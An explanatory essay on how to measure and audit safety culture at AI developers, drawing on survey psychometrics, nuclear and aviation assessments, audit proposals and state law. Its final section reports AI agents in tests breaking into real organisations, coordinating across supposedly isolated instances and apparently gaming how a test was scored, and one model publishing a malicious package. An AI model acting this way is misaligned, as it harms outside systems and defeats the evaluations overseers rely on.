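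*Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, 2026) describes a scale for measuring how managers lead teams that work with AI tools. Akben and Coyne defined 36 behaviours, such as disclosing the limits of an AI system or making it safe to question its output, and wrote five items for each. Paid panellists with doctorates rated how well each item matched its intended definition and several neighbouring ones, and 174 of the 180 items met all the criteria. In surveys of 590 managers, 177 items loaded most strongly on the intended factor. Although nearly all the items met these tests, Akben and Coyne kept only three per behaviour, or 108 in all.

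So most of the 72 discarded items had not failed. The Nordic team cut mainly to remove faults, and Akben and Coyne cut mainly to make the scale shorter, which is reasonable if people are going to finish it. The usual danger is that the items which correlate best survive, and these may be near-copies of each other. Akben and Coyne say they also considered how much of each definition the items covered, but they haven't published the wording, so outsiders can't check. (Coyne works for a company, Signalead.)

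They tested three forms of the survey on 601 new managers. On one common index of fit, a perfect model scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The two shorter forms scored 0.95 and 0.98, and the longest, with 51 items, scored 0.89. NOSACQ-50 does no better, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 for its final dimensions across its trials.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Once the items are settled, their developers check reliability. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach popularised in 1951. If all items have about the same spread of answers, it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

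α = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Six items that correlate at 0.4 on average have a reliability of (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. Roughly speaking, the score from these six items would correlate at 0.80 with the score from six other items of the same kind. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum.

Alpha is easy to raise by adding items. Twelve items with the same average correlation give 0.89, and thirty items with an average correlation of only 0.25 give 0.91. *Validation study of the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ) in public hospitals*, a test in 27 Chinese hospitals, also reported an alpha of 0.91 for the whole questionnaire, but as low as 0.66 for single dimensions. A manager who wants to know about one dimension therefore needs the alpha for that dimension.

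In the first Nordic trial, the management empowerment scale had four items and an alpha of 0.73. A second trial, with 288 Swedish food workers, used three more items, and alpha was 0.88. The additional items would have raised alpha to about 0.83 through length alone, so the rest of the increase must come from better items or a different workforce.

Alpha can also be suspiciously high. The highest alpha among Akben and Coyne's three-item scales was 0.94, which requires an average correlation of about 0.84 between items. People who agree with one such item nearly always agree with the others, so the second and third may add little information.

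None of this shows that a score is stable over time. If a popular colleague resigned yesterday, all six answers may be gloomier than last week but still consistent with each other. To test stability, researchers give the same people the same survey again after a short interval, as Deilkås and Hofoss did in Norway. None of the four Nordic trials included a retest, and Akben and Coyne leave theirs for future research. A company that plans to compare this year's score with last year's needs a retest to tell an improvement from ordinary fluctuation.

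### A reliable measure of the wrong thing

A high alpha doesn't show that a survey is valid. Suppose an AI developer writes six items on whether staff know the procedure for reporting a failed evaluation. People who know one part of the procedure tend to know the rest, so the answers correlate strongly and alpha is high. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone reports a failure two days before a launch.

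This mistake is common in information security. Uchendu, Nurse and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a cyber security culture*, reviewed 58 papers published from 2010 to 2020 and concluded that researchers mainly use questionnaires to assess knowledge or awareness of security policy. One test for small companies counted an employee's knowledge as adequate if they got half the answers right. In another study, only three of ten employees agreed before a training session that they would never give anyone their password, and afterwards all of them knew not to. A better test would have been to have a stranger phone them a month later and try to persuade them to reveal it.

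The review's own tally is less lopsided than its conclusion. It lists 13 studies under knowledge or awareness and 19 under factors of security culture in general, with a few in both groups. But studies in the general group can still ask narrow questions about knowledge. One of their questionnaires includes "I understand how information security is managed in ABC to protect information", where ABC stands for the company. An employee could truthfully agree and still let a stranger into the server room.

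The survey should also measure knowledge, since an engineer can't report a flaw if she doesn't know whom to tell. Knowledge should have its own dimension, so that high scores for knowing the policy don't offset low scores for following it.

The best check on validity is a criterion from outside the survey, which is where many surveys are weakest. In the first Nordic trial, better scores on all seven dimensions went with fewer safety violations, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.40. However, the same workers rated the climate and reported the violations, on the same form. A worker who is fed up with the site may give low marks for everything and also be franker about breaking rules. Kines and colleagues accept that this probably inflated the correlations. They also compared averages for 34 building sites, where individual moods partly cancel out, and found correlations from −0.25 to −0.66,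 the weakest of which could be due to chance. That is better evidence, though a site where everyone is fed up would still do badly on both measures. Kines and colleagues recommend that future studies use criteria from another source, as Zohar did in 1980 with his safety inspectors.

Akben and Coyne's scale has the same problem, but worse, because managers rate their own leadership and also supply the outcome data. Managers in the second sample rated themselves 5.75 out of 7 on average for making it safe to disagree about AI output. Their teams might have rated them lower, and a manager who punishes bad news without noticing it would probably score well.

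An AI developer could check the survey against its own records. If teams with high scores for reporting also log failed evaluations faster, the survey is probably measuring something real.

### Who answers, and who dares to

Anonymity and confidentiality are different promises. In an anonymous survey, nobody can connect the answers to a person. In a confidential one, somebody could, and promises not to reveal them. The NOSACQ-50 form promises confidentiality and allows people to skip any question. It also asks for year of birth, sex and managerial position, which would be enough to identify most members of a nine-person research team. (Companies usually withhold results for very small groups for this reason.)

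The way a survey is delivered can also affect whether staff trust it. In the first Nordic trial, workers filled in the form at the building site during working hours, with a researcher in the room. An AI developer is more likely to email a link, and software engineers know that a link can easily contain an identifier that reveals who answered. A survey run by an outside body, with no company login, would be easier to trust.

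Fear of reprisal distorts survey results because some people don't answer and others give the answer they think is safe. In item 18 of NOSACQ-50, employees rate how far they agree that fear of sanctions from management discourages employees from reporting near misses. Those with the most reason to agree also have the most reason not to say so in writing. Strong agreement is therefore informative, but employees might strongly disagree either because they aren't afraid or because they are too afraid to admit it.

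Survey results can be too high if staff who feel unable to raise concerns are less likely to answer. Suppose 60% of staff answer, and 80% of them say they feel able to raise concerns, but only 40% of those who don't answer feel able to. The true figure for the company is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, or 64%, so the published figure of 80% is 16 points too high. If one in eight of those who said yes did so only out of caution, the true figure falls to 58%.

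The company doesn't know what the 40% who didn't answer think. If none of them feel able to raise concerns, the figure for all staff is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 88%. The width of this range equals the share of staff who didn't answer, so it would shrink to 10 points if 90% answered. A high response rate reduces the possible error from missing answers, but it doesn't make the answers honest. They may be less honest if the company raises the rate by having managers chase their own teams.

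Skipped questions have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture?*, a study of a large hospital trust, scored each SAQ statement by the share of respondents who agreed with it and, as is normal, left out blanks. If 60 people agree that they can speak up, 20 disagree and 20 skip the question, the score is 75%, although only 60 of the 100 said they could. A company should publish the number of blanks next to the score, especially for questions about fear.

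The best remedy is to ask some of the staff who didn't answer. In a company of 1,000 where 400 didn't answer, an outside interviewer could contact 50 of them at random. If 20 of the 50 feel able to raise concerns, the estimate for the whole company is 64%, give or take about five points. This estimate is reliable only if nearly all 50 are willing to talk, and people who ignored an anonymous form may well ignore the interviewer too. If too many do, the honest course is to publish the range from 48% to 88%.

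## What can an audit find that a survey cannot?

An auditor can check what a company did, while a survey collects what its staff are willing to say. Employees who ignored the questionnaire still went to meetings, approved launches and wrote messages, and an auditor can study all of these. (In nuclear power and aviation the usual word is "assessment". Most assessors run a survey too, then use interviews, observation and records to work out what the answers mean.)

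### Three layers of culture

The American organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided an organisation's culture into three layers, which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2024) summarise in *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2*, a review for the US government. Artefacts are what an outsider can see, such as the office layout, who gets promoted and how people settle conflicts. Stated values are what the organisation professes in mission statements, policies and speeches. Shared assumptions are what its members have learned from past challenges and now take so much for granted that neither staff nor leaders can easily put them into words.

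At an AI developer, the launch checklist is an artefact, and "we don't launch until the safety tests pass" is a stated value. The underlying assumption might be that launch dates don't move, or that a failed test probably means the test is broken. Employees can't report an assumption in a survey if they don't know they hold it.

| Method | What an assessor can learn about failed tests | How it can mislead |
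|---|---|---|
| Survey | How many staff believe that a failed test delays a launch, and in which teams | People answer cautiously, or from hearsay |
| Interview | What happened after the last failure, and why somebody kept quiet | Memories are partial, and people protect themselves |
| Focus group | What colleagues treat as too obvious to explain | One confident speaker can set the tone |
| Observation | Who speaks at a launch review, and whether anyone asks about the test | People behave better when someone is watching |
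| Document review | What the rules require, and who may stop a launch | Staff may ignore the rules |
| Records of past decisions | What the company did each time a test failed | Failures that nobody wrote down are missing |

Records of past decisions are the best way to identify the assumptions, especially when the assessor can ask the people involved to explain them. Suppose 85% of staff agree in a survey that a failed safety test delays a launch. An auditor reviews the last 12 launches and finds that a safety test failed in the two weeks before seven of them. The company postponed two of the seven. Before the other five, somebody raised the limit, reran the test until it passed or decided that the failure didn't matter.

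If everyone who made the five decisions explains that the date was already fixed, the auditor has found a shared assumption, even though all five decisions may have been right. The 85% also answered honestly, since the whole company hears about a postponed launch but hardly anyone hears that somebody raised a limit on a Thursday evening.

### How nuclear plants do it

Nuclear power has the most settled procedure for assessing safety culture. The IAEA published a guide to self-assessment in 2016 and sends outside teams to plants that ask for a review. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves most assessments to the plants' owners, but asks for more independent assessments as a plant's safety performance gets worse.

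A nuclear plant's owner may use the plant's own staff for a self-assessment. An independent assessment needs people with no responsibility for the departments under review, though they may come from another of the owner's plants. A third-party assessment needs outsiders, and the NRC expects one from any plant in the worst category that still allows a reactor to run. NRC inspectors then examine that assessment and can carry out their own.

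The team usually combines nuclear professionals, often from other plants, with specialists in organisational behaviour. An experienced operator notices when a crew skips a step, and a psychologist knows how to run a group discussion without steering it. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The team agrees the scope with the plant's managers and reads its documents, including staff reports of equipment problems, investigations of past events, repair backlogs and earlier surveys.
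2. It surveys the workforce and breaks the answers down by department and rank.
3. It interviews managers and staff individually, and holds focus groups of people of similar rank, so that nobody has to criticise a supervisor who is in the room.
4. It watches ordinary work, such as shift handovers, planning meetings and maintenance jobs.
5. It describes the culture as it finds it, and only then compares that description with a standard. The IAEA's guide keeps these two stages apart because a team that starts from the standard tends to see only what the standard mentions.
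6. It presents the findings to managers and staff. The managers draw up a plan, and somebody returns later to check what came of it.

The IAEA's current standard has ten traits. One is that staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and another is a questioning attitude, which includes treating a minor problem as a possible sign of a bigger one.

The team analyses the evidence from each method separately before combining it. It has more confidence in a finding that several methods support. When methods disagree, the team looks for the reason instead of averaging the results. Suppose the maintenance department scores well in the survey for raising concerns, but the night shift has filed almost no problem reports in a year. People in a focus group then explain that the night supervisor likes staff to fix things quietly. The staff do feel free to speak to him, so their survey answers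 were accurate, but the plant's management never hears about the faults.

Old records can be an audit's most telling evidence. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Photographs taken two years earlier, kept in the plant's own files, showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. An attitude survey would not have found them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later made safety culture a formal part of its reactor oversight.

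### A regulator that stopped at the survey

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had more trouble using anything more than a questionnaire. In December 2020 Congress told the FAA's Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines, to assess its own safety culture every year. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the first two assessments.

For the 2022 assessment, the office hired a firm whose general questionnaire on organisational culture sorts workplace norms into constructive, passive/defensive and aggressive/defensive. Only 30% of staff replied. Respondents saw the office as more passive and less constructive than senior managers wanted. At the office's request, the firm had added 13 questions, ten of them about reporting safety concerns. But the main questionnaire did not measure safety culture directly, and some respondents couldn't see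 what it had to do with their jobs.

The 2023 survey was better. FAA researchers wrote more than 80 questions, most of them on the IAEA's ten traits, and gave each respondent a random 20, two for each trait. Respondents took under eight minutes on average, and a neutral third party ran the survey to protect their anonymity. The response rate rose to 37%, still well below the 70% or more that the NRC gets in its own surveys. The office's officials concluded that employees feel free to speak up without fear of retribution, and that leaders should explain their decisions better and be more visible as role models.

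A survey with a 37% response rate gives the least support to the conclusion about speaking up. Even if every respondent had felt free to speak, the true share of staff who did could have been anywhere from 37% to 100%. The mix of managers and front-line staff among the respondents matched the workforce, but people of the same rank can still differ in how frightened they are.

The committee supported the new questions but called a survey only "the initial step" in a dialogue between managers and staff. It had seen no evidence that the most senior managers were taking part in such a dialogue. The office had used focus groups after the 2022 survey but had no results to show when it briefed the committee a year later. The committee also thought annual surveys were too frequent, since the culture of a large organisation changes slowly. It noted that the NRC waits three to five years between surveys,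 and recommended that Congress let the office spend some years on focus groups and on telling staff what it had changed.

A low survey score from one staff group may be the first sign of trouble that reaches an AI developer's board. An earlier National Academies report, from 2016, therefore goes too far for these companies in calling survey metrics "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". But it is a fair warning to an organisation that has only a survey score.

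### High scores for reporting, and little reported

*When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what interviews add to a survey. The researchers assessed cybersecurity culture in two countries at their employer, DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, energy installations and other hazardous equipment. Their survey had 62 items on subjects such as passwords, email and incident reporting. In Country 1, 174 of 258 people replied (67%), and in Country 2, 34 of 113 did (30%). The researchers then interviewed 20 employees in Country 1 and 10 in Country 2.

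The survey results looked good, with average scores from 3.86 to 4.68 out of 5 and incident reporting among the three highest dimensions in both countries. The interviewees also said they would be comfortable reporting an incident. But when asked what they had reported, they nearly always named phishing (fraudulent emails), which they can report with a button in their email program. Most didn't know how to report anything else, or what else was worth reporting.

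Both results can be true, because people who press the button whenever they see a suspicious email will sincerely agree that they report incidents. The survey measured their willingness to report, and the interviews showed how narrowly they understood "incident". A survey would falsely reassure an AI developer in the same way if its product engineers took "incident" to mean a service outage.

The most solid evidence came by accident. Country 2 had a policy against links in emails, so some employees reported the survey invitation, which contained a link, as phishing. This probably lowered the response rate, but it showed the researchers how staff actually treat a suspicious email, which no survey item could have done. Bach and colleagues conclude that good results in phishing tests may reflect a rule against links rather than a strong culture. However, their paper is inconsistent about which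 country had done better in those tests, so it offers little evidence about why the countries differed.

None of the external workers in Country 1 responded to interview invitations, although they made up 97 of the 174 survey respondents there. Some interviewees worried about them because they often lacked company computers and had little security training. An auditor with access to login records and the incident log could have checked which devices external workers used and whether anyone had reported something other than an email.

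### What auditors would see at an AI developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a favourable finding about one model may be weak evidence about the others or about how the company makes decisions. The paper defines four assurance levels, which differ in how much auditors may see and how much they must take on trust.

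| Level | Typical length | What auditors see of the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, signed statements, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across safety, security, policy and product | $1 million or more |
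| 3. High | Several years | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety as people write them | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

An audit can also draw on board minutes, approval emails, informal conversations and seats at meetings. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of such systems and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They describe level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible.

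Whether auditors would catch the engineer's broken scoring script may depend on the level of the audit. At level 1, they rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they would probably read that the model passed. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, so they could notice that the script counts crashed runs as refusals if this test is in the sample. They would also compare the written release process with what staff say happens. If the company ran a failed test three times and kept the best result, they should be able to find that too.

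Culture is a small part of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues list it under governance, next to decision-making and incident response, and want auditors to review it once or twice a year. They say assessors of AI companies rarely look at it today. They also expect staff interviews to reveal habits of cutting corners, which may point to gaps in the technical safeguards. But the proposal mentions a "cross-functional safety culture assessment" only at level 3, in a single phrase, and gives no method for it.

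That seems a level too high. Level 3 is hard mostly for technical reasons, such as the difficulty of proving that a company has declared all its large training runs. Focus groups need no new technology, and level 2 auditors already have the decision records and the interviews. A team with one or two specialists in organisational behaviour could carry out most of the nuclear procedure at level 2.

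### What Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. Each year, an auditor has to examine whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls for doing so, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. (Both are law firms.)

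Those audits will examine culture only indirectly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a page that tracks the bill, a developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks that includes internal governance, report serious incidents, and give staff internal channels for raising concerns, among other duties. None of these duties is about culture as such. The Illinois General Assembly defined the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which in Schein's terms are artefacts and stated values.

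An auditor could confirm that a confidential reporting channel exists without asking whether staff dare to use it. A year without reports might mean that nothing went wrong, or that staff don't trust the channel.

But the law leaves room for an auditor in Illinois to examine safety culture. Financial auditors who assess internal controls already consider the "control environment", which includes whether managers have built a culture of honesty, because a control works only if people don't override it. An auditor could argue that the rule "stop the launch if a test fails" is a control, and ask how often someone has overridden it. Whether auditors will do so depends on the standards the profession adopts before 2028. The public may not learn much either way, since a developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency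 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### Staging, fees and vagueness

A company that knows when auditors are coming can coach its staff and tidy its files. This is a serious objection to the level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the near future, because auditors at that level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. For higher levels, the researchers propose random sampling of logs, inspections at short notice, and protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst.

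Random sampling takes little enough effort to use at every level. Suppose a developer has made 50 launch decisions and would prefer that an auditor not see five of them. If the company chooses which ten the auditor reads, it will leave out all five. If the auditor picks ten at random from a complete list, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 69%, and it rises to 93% if the auditor picks 20.

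Past records are also harder to fake than a meeting is to stage, since someone would have to alter old messages that dozens of colleagues received. But this advantage is greatest in the first audit. Once staff know that auditors read their messages, they may settle awkward questions by phone, and the records will gradually become less reliable. Interviews and whistleblowers then become more important.

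Fees are the harder problem because, under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and hires its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors depending on a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they audit or auditing a company they used to work for. Their scheme requires someone other than the audited company to pay for audits from level 3 upwards, and they call for progress on new ways of paying by the end of 2026.

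Other industries often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees as the most that should come from one client. An audit firm that served six AI developers equally and nobody else would get 17% from each, so it would need other business to stay under the limit. (Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against AI risks, and those organisations could gain from an audit requirement. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the proposal is not a neutral party's design.)

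Public money alone wouldn't remove the problem, so someone has to check the auditors, whoever pays them. The National Academies, drawing on a review by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, say that before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator lacked independence from industry and had too few staff and too little technical competence.

The last objection is that culture is too vague to audit, and a National Academies committee partly agrees. In 2020 a US government watchdog criticised the FAA for giving its inspectors no guidance on evaluating an airline's safety culture. The committee replied that no one could expect a regulator to judge culture through inspections alone. The FAA decided that a full assessment with surveys, workshops and interviews would cost too much for routine use and need expertise its inspectors lacked. Instead, it gave them prompts for recording worrying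 behaviour. The committee thought these might be enough to catch surface signs of a weak culture.

Two competent auditors could easily place the same developer on different maturity levels. But an auditor can skip the rating and ask who has the power to stop a launch, when somebody last used that power, and what happened to that person afterwards. An auditor might find, for example, that tests failed before seven launches and the company postponed two of them. The company could dispute that finding with evidence.

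## Does a good safety culture score predict safe conduct?

A good score predicts safe conduct to some extent. In many industries, staff who rate their workplace's safety climate highly also behave more safely, and groups with high scores tend to have fewer accidents. But the link is loose, and organisations with good scores still have serious accidents. No published study seems to have tested the link at an AI developer.

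Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome. A survey at the engineer's company would have predictive validity if the teams that scored well in January were quicker to report broken tests in June.

### Behaviour and injuries

Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, call safety climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes" and cite meta-analyses by Christian et al. (2009), Beus et al. (2010) and Nahrgang et al. (2011).

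Christian and colleagues gathered 90 studies, whose subjects included nurses, infantry soldiers and Swedish fishermen. They separated the studies that compared individuals from those that compared the average scores of work groups or whole organisations.

| Outcome | Correlation with climate, individuals | Correlation with climate, groups |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 0.49 (31 samples) | 0.51 (10 samples) |
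| Accidents and injuries | −0.14 (27 samples) | −0.39 (13 samples) |

A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents. (These figures include an upward adjustment for unreliable questionnaires. Without it, the group correlation with accidents is −0.34.)

If scores and accident rates both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 means that about 63% of groups with an above-average climate would have fewer accidents than average, compared with 50% if climate made no difference. For individuals, the figure is 54%. With a link of this strength, a director could reasonably use the scores to decide which departments to look at first, but not to conclude that a particular department is safe.

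Climate probably predicts behaviour better than it predicts accidents, because luck plays a large part in accidents. A worker can climb a ladder carelessly for years without falling. The behaviour figures may also be too high because people usually rated the climate and their own behaviour on the same form, as in the first Nordic trial. In the studies of individuals, 92% of the outcomes were self-reported.

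That objection is weaker for accidents. In the studies of groups, the correlation was −0.42 when researchers took accident data from medical or official records and −0.21 when they asked the workers, though only two samples relied on workers' reports.

For AI developers, the most relevant behaviour is probably safety participation, which includes raising concerns, helping colleagues and whistle-blowing. Among individuals, it correlated with safety climate at 0.59, compared with 0.48 for following mandatory rules. The difference could be due to chance, but climate plausibly matters most for actions that nobody can order people to take.

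### Accidents also change the score

Suppose two building sites have the same safety climate in January. In March, a scaffold collapses at one site through bad luck. In June, a researcher surveys both sites and counts the injuries of the past year. The workers who saw the collapse now think less of their managers, so the site with more injuries has the lower score. The researcher finds the expected correlation, although the safety climate did not cause the accident.

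Many studies compare survey answers about the current safety climate with injuries that have already happened. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, argued that such studies measure the effect of injuries on climate, and analysed them separately from studies that counted later injuries. For groups, the correlation between climate and injuries was −0.29 in the ten samples with earlier injuries and −0.24 in the 11 with later ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a weaker correlation when climate was measured afterwards (−0.22) than when it was measured beforehand (−0.33), but she mixed individuals with groups. Neither difference is large enough to show which effect is stronger. It seems likely that a poor climate leads to injuries and that injuries also damage the climate.

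The forward-looking average also hides a lot of variation. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in different settings could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces a better score might precede more injuries. Management's commitment to safety was the only dimension that consistently predicted later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30 across ten samples. Scores for safety procedures and for communication each had a correlation of +0.19, but four samples each are too few to conclude that they do harm.

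The correlation between scores and injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period after the survey. This seems to conflict with the National Academies committee's advice that annual surveys of the FAA's safety office were too frequent. Perhaps the underlying culture changes slowly while the climate changes with every reorganisation or new manager. If so, a survey run every three years would probably predict little about the third year.

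Some safety climate surveys correlate more strongly with injuries because they include items on how dangerous the job is, and dangerous jobs cause more injuries whatever the climate. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it asked its security testers whether their work was risky and counted the answers in their climate score.

### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Staff injuries are a poor measure of the harm that AI developers worry about. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, where the company had emphasised personal safety over the safety of the refining process. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, but reactor accidents are too rare to use as a measure. An older review for the NRC noted that evidence of culture affecting safety was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

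Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, dealt with the problem by using smaller events that might be early signs of trouble. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 US nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site and received 2,876 usable replies. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows seven of the measures. Correlations that could easily be due to chance are in italics.

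| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | *−0.21* | −0.36 |
| Level of NRC oversight | *−0.23* | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36 | *−0.22* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | *−0.11* | −0.31 |
| Staff injuries | *0.01* | *−0.25* |

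The 2011 column is the real test of prediction because the survey came before that year's outcomes. Seven of the 11 correlations for that year were statistically significant, when chance alone would usually produce at most one. The correlation with staff injuries was not significant in either year. The questions were mostly about nuclear safety, such as whether it takes priority over production, which may explain why they predicted trouble with the reactor better than injuries. An AI developer should likewise ask about the hazard it wants to predict.

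These correlations don't prove that culture caused the difference. A site with old equipment might have demoralised staff in 2010 and more shutdowns in both years. Some of the other measures count inspection findings that NRC inspectors had themselves linked to problems such as poor decision-making, which makes agreement with a culture survey less impressive. Results for single dimensions were also unstable. Training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but in 2011 it was −0.09. (Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and one for the industry's own safety institute, both of which had promoted safety culture.)

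Still, this is the best evidence available for an industry that fears rare disasters. It links survey results to emergency shutdowns and chemical impurities, which staff can't easily hide. None of the sites had a meltdown, so any link between these events and one is an assumption.

Morrow and colleagues also describe a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin that may explain why the correlations are modest. A group's climate predicted how motivated its members were to work safely, motivation affected their behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but climate itself did not. Each step in such a chain weakens the correlation between climate and accidents.

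### Good scores before an accident

In 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre Alpha platform, and gas surrounded the platform but didn't ignite. Most of the crew left by helicopter, while about 35 people stayed, restored the main power in breach of several safety rules, and pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until the gas stopped. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame the loss of control on a business culture that had extended its drive for better performance to safety-critical work.

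The platform's staff had taken part in a safety culture survey the year before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey's results with two investigations of the blowout. The survey had given a favourable picture, but the investigators described serious weaknesses. He concluded that such surveys have little power to predict accidents.

A Dutch air force squadron had a similar experience in 2013. A few weeks after a safety culture survey, one of its helicopters hit a lamp post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, compared the survey with the official investigation. The survey used descriptions from the five-level maturity scale. It rated the squadron as very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and how it handled rule-breaking,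 but the investigators named both as causes of the accident.

The title of that paper is too strong, because a single accident can't establish an inverse relationship, even with Snorre Alpha as a second case. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members had replied, and 32% of those chose a description in which crews also broke rules for operational advantage. That looks like a warning sign, which the overall rating understated.

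Both studies also started from an accident that happened to follow a survey. A platform with a good score and no blowout probably wouldn't have prompted a paper. Suppose 80 of 100 platforms have good scores and a 5% chance of a serious accident, while the other 20 have poor scores and a 20% chance. We would expect four accidents in each group. The survey identifies the platforms with four times the risk, yet half of the expected accidents would be on platforms with good scores.

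Snorre Alpha is compatible with the modest correlations from the meta-analyses, but it shows that a good score isn't enough to conclude that an organization is safe. If 85% of an AI developer's staff say they trust the launch process, the board learns something about how likely safe conduct is in general, but very little about whether the next launch will be safe.

### When more reports mean fewer errors

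Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units found higher recorded error rates in the better-led units, the opposite of what she expected. The most likely explanation was that nurses in these units were more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses in the other units hid them for fear of blame.

Her sample was small, but the problem is general because the number of reported errors depends on both how many errors people make and what share of them they report. Suppose one AI team makes 20 testing errors a year and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The records will show 16 errors for the first team and eight for the second, so a manager who trusts them will reward the second team even though it makes twice as many errors.

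Injury counts have the same flaw. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or losing a bonus. If workers in a poor safety climate hide more injuries than those in a good one, the records make the poor climate look safer than it is, and the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than the published correlations.

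An AI developer therefore can't test a culture survey by checking whether high-scoring teams report fewer incidents. Those teams may report more, and a rise in reports after a safety programme could be an early sign that the programme is working.

### What an AI developer could count

A better outcome measure doesn't depend on people's willingness to report problems, or is used where somebody knows how many problems there were to find.

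| Outcome | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Events that could have caused harm but didn't | Open teams report more of them |
| Overridden safety findings | The share of failed tests after which a launch went ahead without a fix | Some overrides are right, and teams can lower the count by running fewer tests |
| Time to escalate | Hours between a failed test and the news reaching someone who can stop the launch | Failures that nobody passed on have no end time |
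| Planted faults | The share of deliberately inserted flaws that staff report | Staff may feel tricked, or watch only for plants |

Time to escalate is a promising measure because computers already record when a test ran and when messages about it were sent. The analyst has to include failures that were never escalated, or a team that hides its worst results will have an excellent average. Someone outside the team needs to judge overrides by reading the reasons for them, without knowing the team's survey score.

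A company that plants faults itself knows how many there are to report. It could insert 40 harmless flaws into its test scripts over a year, like the one that counted crashed runs as refusals. If staff report 30 of them, the reporting rate is 75%. Companies already do something similar with fake phishing emails. Planting faults will damage the trust it is supposed to measure unless the company tells staff about the practice beforehand and publishes only group results.

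Real incidents provide more detail. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the main aim of the attack seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

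According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. A study of culture would need to know whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the attack during those nine days, which the dates don't show. If someone noticed and hesitated to raise it, the problem was cultural, but if nobody noticed, the company needed better monitoring.

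According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with some break-ins as early as April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI had one incident and Anthropic had three, but these counts don't show that OpenAI has the better safety culture. The companies may have run different numbers of tests, and a company that searches its old logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't. A survey taken now wouldn't show which culture is better either, because staff at both companies know what happened in July, and that would affect their answers.

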